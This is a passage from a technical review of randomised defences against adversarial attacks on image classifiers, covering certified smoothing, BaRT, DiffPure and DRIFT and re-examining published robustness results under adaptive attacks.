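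Random resizing and padding creates no such overlap. It turns a photograph into one of 12,528 frames, and even a slight change to the photograph changes practically all of them. The original and the altered photograph can therefore have no frame in common. A base classifier could label every frame of the original correctly and every frame of the altered one wrongly, so the random choices alone provide no guarantee. Any guarantee would have to come from limits on the network. It also couldn't cover changes of up to 8 levels on the images that Athalye and colleagues attacked, because they fooled the classifier with changes that small.

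RSE is different because its first noise layer adds Gaussian noise directly to the pixels. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so everything after that layer, including the other noise layers, can count as the base classifier. RSE averages probabilities instead of counting votes, but Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that gives the same formula for averaged scores. With RSE's input noise of 0.2 and average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius would be 0.26.

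Liu and colleagues do not state such a certificate, and the theorem was published after their paper. Cohen and colleagues describe both RSE and region-based classification as similar to smoothing but without proven guarantees. When RSE is certified this way, the noise deeper in the network could help only by changing the average scores. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) proves a form of robustness for injected noise from a broad family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and its experiments show that more noise reduces accuracy.

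RSE would also need many more draws. If all 50 draws vote for the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that the label's true probability is at least 87%, which certifies a radius of 0.23. With the 10 draws that Liu and colleagues recommend for speed, even a unanimous vote puts the lower limit barely above 50%, and the certified radius is almost zero.

### What a certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, after 100 more to guess the top class. They accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Each CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on one graphics card and each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so they certified only 500 ImageNet images. These are their results for the best noise level at each radius:

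| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but makes the images harder to recognise, even for a base classifier trained on noisy images.

Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 draws, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the correct class may lead so narrowly that the classifier usually abstains.

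### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods clean the noisy copies before classifying them. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes diffusion-denoised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The classifier doesn't have to learn to recognise very noisy images.

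However, the denoiser also makes errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate them, and reports the best l2 certified accuracy so far on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) again uses differential privacy, this time to analyse a denoiser that adapts to the image. On 250 ImageNet images, taking five votes instead of one raised the method's certified accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy.

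Other work reduces the computation needed for sampling. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses tighter confidence intervals, which improve the certificates without extra runs of the network. It tests these intervals with 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the largest gains, with certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested against. These radii are not comparable with l2 radii of the same size, because an l1 limit of 3.0 allows a far smaller change than an l2 limit of 3.0 when the attacker spreads it over many pixels. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so the certificate applies only to the approximation unless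 it accounts for the approximation error.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, ranks Cohen and colleagues' type of certificate above those from differential privacy and Rényi divergence. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that researchers had shown was feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) now offer a competitor without noise in *LipNeXt*. The output of their networks can never change by more than the l2 length of the change to the input, so the certificates hold with certainty and need no sampling. The researchers scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters, and report gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 over earlier networks of this kind.

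## Is it the randomness that makes these defences robust?

In randomised smoothing, the random draws only estimate a fixed quantity, so the guarantee doesn't depend on surprising the attacker. The defences of 2017 and 2018 relied instead on the idea that a classifier is harder to fool when the attacker can't predict what it will do. If that is right, adding randomness should make a classifier more robust, and removing it should make the classifier less robust.

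### Adding more randomness

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) introduces Randomized Squeezing, a randomised version of an earlier defence called feature squeezing. Feature squeezing uses a median filter, for example, to remove fine detail that an attacker could exploit. Randomized Squeezing first adds a random number between −δ and δ to every colour value, with δ set to 0.1 on ImageNet, or about 25 levels out of 255. It needs no retraining and runs the network only once per image.

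The noise improved on squeezing alone when the attacker knew the network but not the defence. On ImageNet, with median smoothing, the classifier correctly labelled 53% of FGSM images and 70% of Carlini-Wagner images, while region-based classification correctly labelled 35% and 79%. These results come from only 100 adversarial images per attack.

Attackers who knew the defence beat Randomized Squeezing, region-based classification and random cropping, using expectation over transformation (EOT) and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With more randomness, they needed more steps or larger changes to the input. Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomness could therefore still protect applications where an attacker must work in real time or keep the distortion small. Requiring a larger change makes a classifier more robust, but requiring more steps only slows the attacker down.

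The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses far more randomness. It picks at random from a large pool of image transformations, such as blurring, noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order and at random strengths. Raff and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

Some of these transformations have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used the network's gradients in their attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that this made the attack much too weak. They rebuilt BaRT, since its code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16 levels. Their version had a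 clean accuracy of 88.1%.

Attacks using imitation gradients left BaRT with 52.3% accuracy. Treating every transformation as if it left the image unchanged reduced that to 36.5%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed, and imitations only for the rest, reduced it to 25.2%. The imitations worked poorly partly because the networks could move information by only about 11 pixels, so they could not reproduce a crop that shifts the picture further.

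Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and ran an automated search for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. They also strengthened the attack in three ways:

- They averaged the class scores over the draws and computed one loss from the average, where ordinary EOT averages a separate loss for each draw.
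- They gave more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers.
- They added momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps.

The table gives the defence's accuracy under each attack. The budget was 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Imagenette.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
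| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Strengthened attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, ordinary EOT made a nearly defenceless classifier look robust. All three changes mattered. Momentum alone reduced accuracy only to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it only to 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to how much the gradient varies from draw to draw. Stronger versions of the attack had less variable gradients, and even the best one needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off.

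AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, was the least effective attack. It usually stops working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once, and with a random classifier that one error may be luck. Even when any error at any point counted as a success for the attack, accuracy on Imagenette was 77.3%.

They also compared random transformations with adversarial training, and tried combining the two:

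| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| Both | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations provide some robustness, but adversarial training provides more for about the same loss of clean accuracy. Combining the two raised accuracy under attack from 29.9% with random transformations alone to 41.3%, which is still below adversarial training alone. On Imagenette, adding adversarial training made little difference, probably because training used only 50 attack steps per image, far too few to find strong adversarial examples for this classifier.

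### Did attackers need to average over the randomness?

Athalye and colleagues' attack on random resizing and padding averaged gradients over 30 random draws at each of 1,000 steps, but their paper did not show whether the averaging was necessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran the attack with one draw per step, aiming for any wrong label. It succeeded on every image after 200 steps, using 200 gradients instead of the original 30,000. An attack with one draw per step succeeded 99.0% of the time against Guo and colleagues' random transformations.

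Because each step uses a new random draw, many small steps average over the randomness. In the two-pixel example, the steps cancelled because the two patterns pushed in opposite directions, but that evidently did not happen here. Xie and colleagues had also run iterative attacks, but only on fixed patterns. Their defence looked strong because they did not attack the random classifier itself, not because its gradients were too noisy to follow.

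Averaging gradients over several random draws does help an attack when the noise is larger. Gao and colleagues made targeted attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a noise level of 0.5, using 1,000 gradients per image. The attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

### Training a model to ignore the transformations

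Heavy randomness lowers accuracy on clean images, so defenders usually retrain the network on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, because a network that has learned to ignore the transformations behaves as if they were absent.

They illustrate this with one-dimensional data. Each input x comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to each input. Retraining corrects for the mean by moving the decision boundary from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the remaining noise.

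Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Without a defence, and with a budget of ε, this share is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi(1)},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
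|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column fits their argument, since noise raises robustness, retraining removes part of the gain, and the majority vote removes the rest. But the noisy classifiers do worse in both other columns. Noise makes the classifier fail on many inputs near the boundary even without an attack, and the last column excludes those inputs. By the usual definition of robust accuracy, which counts all inputs, noise never helps in this example.

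The example is less informative about networks trained with noise, such as random self-ensemble. In one dimension, training can only move the boundary, whereas in an image classifier it can also change the boundary's shape. Gao and colleagues define a perfectly invariant model as one that gives the same label under every possible transformation of every image:

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

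Such a model may still be easy to fool with small changes to the pixels if the transformation is resizing, but if it is noise that can change each pixel by up to δ in any direction, the model must also resist every adversarial change within that range. In practice, training teaches the network to ignore most random changes but not the worst ones.

Their experiments on Imagenette fit this distinction. With up to six of BaRT's transformations, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, and attacks then succeeded nearly every time. Retraining with Gaussian noise also made attacks more successful, but removed less of the protection.

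### Removing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack three randomised defences on CIFAR-10, both with and without their randomness. To remove the randomness, they fixed the random seed so that the classifier used the same noise for every prediction.

For randomised smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once each prediction combined at least five noisy copies. Fixing the noise removes the defence's certificate, and in theory it should also make the defence easier to attack, because the attacker can optimise against the exact noise. In practice, knowing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions for inputs close to the image. They also found almost no difference between the random and fixed versions of a second defence, which adds noise and then uses an energy-based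 model to move the image towards more likely ones.

The third defence was DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. Like diffusion-denoised smoothing, it adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classifying the result. Lucas and colleagues tested versions that cycled through a fixed list of noise patterns:

| Noise patterns | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
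| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| New noise every time | 88% |

They take this as evidence that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, since the version with one fixed pattern keeps 76% of it. That is reasonable, but changing the noise still adds 21 points. With two patterns, the classifier still changes between runs, so an attacker who computes a gradient with one pattern may face the other. The 83% could be partly due to an attack that did not average over the two patterns. The attack also came from AutoAttack, which did poorly against Sitawarin and colleagues' random classifier.

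A later test suggests that DiffPure's robustness does depend on the attack. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested it on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4 levels. With a ResNet behind it, DiffPure scored 65.4% against PGD when the attacker ignored the defence, and 36.4% when the attacker averaged over draws. With the vision transformer DeiT-S, its score fell from 61.6% to 37.6%. These figures may still be too high, because the researchers didn't have enough memory to compute full gradients through the diffusion process. *DRIFT* also proposes its own defence, which it compares with DiffPure.

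A fixed version is also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose searching a small one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image by trying every point on a grid. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same slice, the defence may be obfuscating its gradients. They demonstrated this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence already known to do so. The grid found adversarial examples for 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of PGD found them for 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%.

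### Sending the same image again

Lucas and colleagues also argue that a fixed version is safer against an attacker who can keep resending the same image, because it gives the same answer each time. Both versions do equally well on the first try, averaged over images and over the choice of the fixed noise, but the random version can only do worse after that. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model beyond the label it outputs.

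Lucas and colleagues confirmed this for randomised smoothing. The random version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies of the input.

The argument applies when both versions are given the same adversarial image. An attacker who knows the fixed noise could make a more effective image against the fixed version, as happened with DiffPure, so the random version may be more robust on the first try. How long that advantage lasts as the attacker retries depends on how the errors are spread across images. If every image had an 88% chance of a correct label on each try, only 68% would be labelled correctly three times in a row and 60% four times in a row, compared with 67% for the fixed version. If instead DiffPure always labelled the same 88% of images correctly and always failed on the rest, retrying would make no difference.

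### When can a random choice help?

Randomness can help a classifier that chooses between models with different weaknesses. Suppose that, for a given image, an attacker can fool model A or model B within the budget, but no single change fools both. Either model on its own has a worst-case accuracy of zero. If the classifier uses A with probability q, an attacker who fools A leaves it right with probability 1 − q, and one who fools B leaves it right with probability q. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore

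$$\min(q,\ 1-q),$$

which is highest at q = ½, when the classifier is right half the time whatever the attacker does.

Neither model achieves that alone, but a fixed combination of the two sometimes does better. In the two-pixel example, a budget of 0.4 is enough to break either pattern but not both, so a random choice guarantees 50% accuracy. A classifier that averages the two margins would always be right, because their average is 1 − (a + b), which never falls below 0.2 at that budget.

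With more models, a majority vote is the natural fixed alternative to a random choice. If an attacker can fool at most two of five models, the vote is always right, while a random choice is right at least 60% of the time. If the attacker can fool four of the five, the vote can fail, but a random choice is still right 20% of the time. A random choice has an advantage over a vote when the attacker can fool at least half of the models but not all of them. An attacker who can retry soon removes that advantage, since a classifier that is right 20% of the time is right on both of two tries only 4% of the time.

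None of this applies when one change fools every version. Athalye and colleagues found such changes for random resizing and padding on every image they tested, as far as ten random draws could show. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their adaptive attacks that defences without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition".

*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a blog post on the limitations paper, recommends splitting a task into independent parts that a model can solve separately. In speech, for example, a system might recognise the same word from different ranges of frequencies. If the system picks a part at random, the attacker has to fool every part. The post also reports no evidence that random pre-processing helps against a white-box attacker, except in certifying robustness through smoothing.

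### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique try to create such differences through training. DRIFT puts four small filters in front of a pretrained network and sends each image through one of them at random. Training keeps the network accurate with every filter while making the filters' gradients point in different directions. For filters with loss gradients g₁ and g₂, the method aims to reduce

$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert \, \lVert g_2 \rVert}\right)^2,$$

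the squared cosine of the angle between them, which it estimates with random probes. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

According to their theorem, an adversarial example made for one filter rarely fools another when this value is small. The theorem doesn't cover an example made for all four filters at once. If four gradients have the same length and are all at right angles, a step along their average still raises the loss for every filter, half as fast as a step aimed at that filter alone. Gradients that point in opposite directions would hinder the attacker more, but the measure squares the cosine, so it gives them the same value as gradients that point in the same direction.

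The training has a large effect in the paper's tests. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels, an attack that averaged five draws per step reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 3.7% when training left out the terms that separate the gradients, but only to 53.8% when training included them. The paper highlights 60.2%, from an attack that also replaced the filters' gradients with an approximation. The filters are differentiable, so the approximation only weakened the attack.

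Five draws per step were too few. For ViT-B/16, another vision transformer, Guesmi and Shafique also tried more:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2 levels | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4 levels | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8 levels | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4 levels, accuracy was still falling by almost six points between 10 and 20 draws, yet the paper's main comparisons use five.

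The transfer tests suggest the same problem. On Inception-v3, an attack on the first filter alone left the other three with accuracies of 58.8%, 47.2% and 43.7%. The paper doesn't give the first filter's own accuracy under this attack. If it was 10% or less, choosing randomly among the four would give at most 40% accuracy. The attack that averages over the filters should be at least as strong, but the paper reports 50.4% accuracy under it.

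Guesmi and Shafique also checked whether DRIFT hides its gradients. They compared the slopes that the gradient predicted in random directions with the slopes they measured, and took a typical error of about 0.005 as a sign that the gradients were informative. But the gradient's typical length was 1.67, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the slope in a random direction would typically be about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The error is as large as the slope, so the check doesn't show that the gradients are accurate.

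If the choice of filter is DRIFT's only randomness, an attacker can get the exact average gradient without random sampling by computing one gradient for each of the four filters. This takes one gradient fewer per step than the paper's main attack. Guesmi and Shafique do not report this test.
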